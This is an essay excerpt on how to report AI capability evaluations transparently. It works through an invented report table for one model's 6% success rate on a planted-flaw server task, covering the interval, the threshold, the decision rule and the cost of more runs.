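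The essay *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* accepts that public documents have to condense information, but says readers should still be able to trace four steps: from task to result, from result to threshold, from threshold to safeguards, and from safeguards to the remaining risk. When a result is weak, the step from result to threshold is the most likely to be left out.

### A model report

The report below is for B's result on the server task. The counts, the command limit and the 5% threshold come from the opening example, and the other details are invented.

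| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the model can exploit the planted flaw and recover the string. B makes no comparison with other models. |
| System | Named model version at its highest reasoning setting, with safeguards switched off |
| Harness and budget | Shell and network tools, a running summary, 100 commands per run, about $10 per run |
| Elicitation | B tried two harnesses on a different server and chose this one before starting the 50 runs |
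| Result | 3 passes in 50 runs, or 6% (exact 95% interval 1.3% to 16.5%) |
| False passes | An expert read all three logs and found that the model had used the planted flaw each time. On a copy of the server without the flaw, the model passed none of 50 runs. |
| False failures | No refusals and no provider errors in the 47 failed runs. Four runs were still making progress at the 100th command. |
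| Positive control | A stronger model passed 9 of 10 runs in the same harness |
| Cost per success | $167 |
| Other harnesses | If harnesses differ with a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, the 95% range for a comparable harness is 1% to 28%. This value is an assumption, not a measurement. |
| Threshold | 5% success rate, fixed before the test |
| Decision rule | Clear the model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 5% |
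| Finding | The model can do the task. B cannot rule out a success rate of 5% or more, and has not shown that the rate is that high. |
| Action | Treat the model as over the threshold |
| What could change the finding | If the true rate is 6%, B would need about 3,100 runs, costing $31,000, for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 5% |

The finding and the action have separate entries so that nobody later quotes the precaution as a measurement. Because four runs were unfinished, a larger command limit might raise the score, so B should report the 6% as a result for 100 commands. The regulator can see from the last entry that a few more runs are unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. The money may be better spent on a second harness, since the range across harnesses is wider than the interval for this one.
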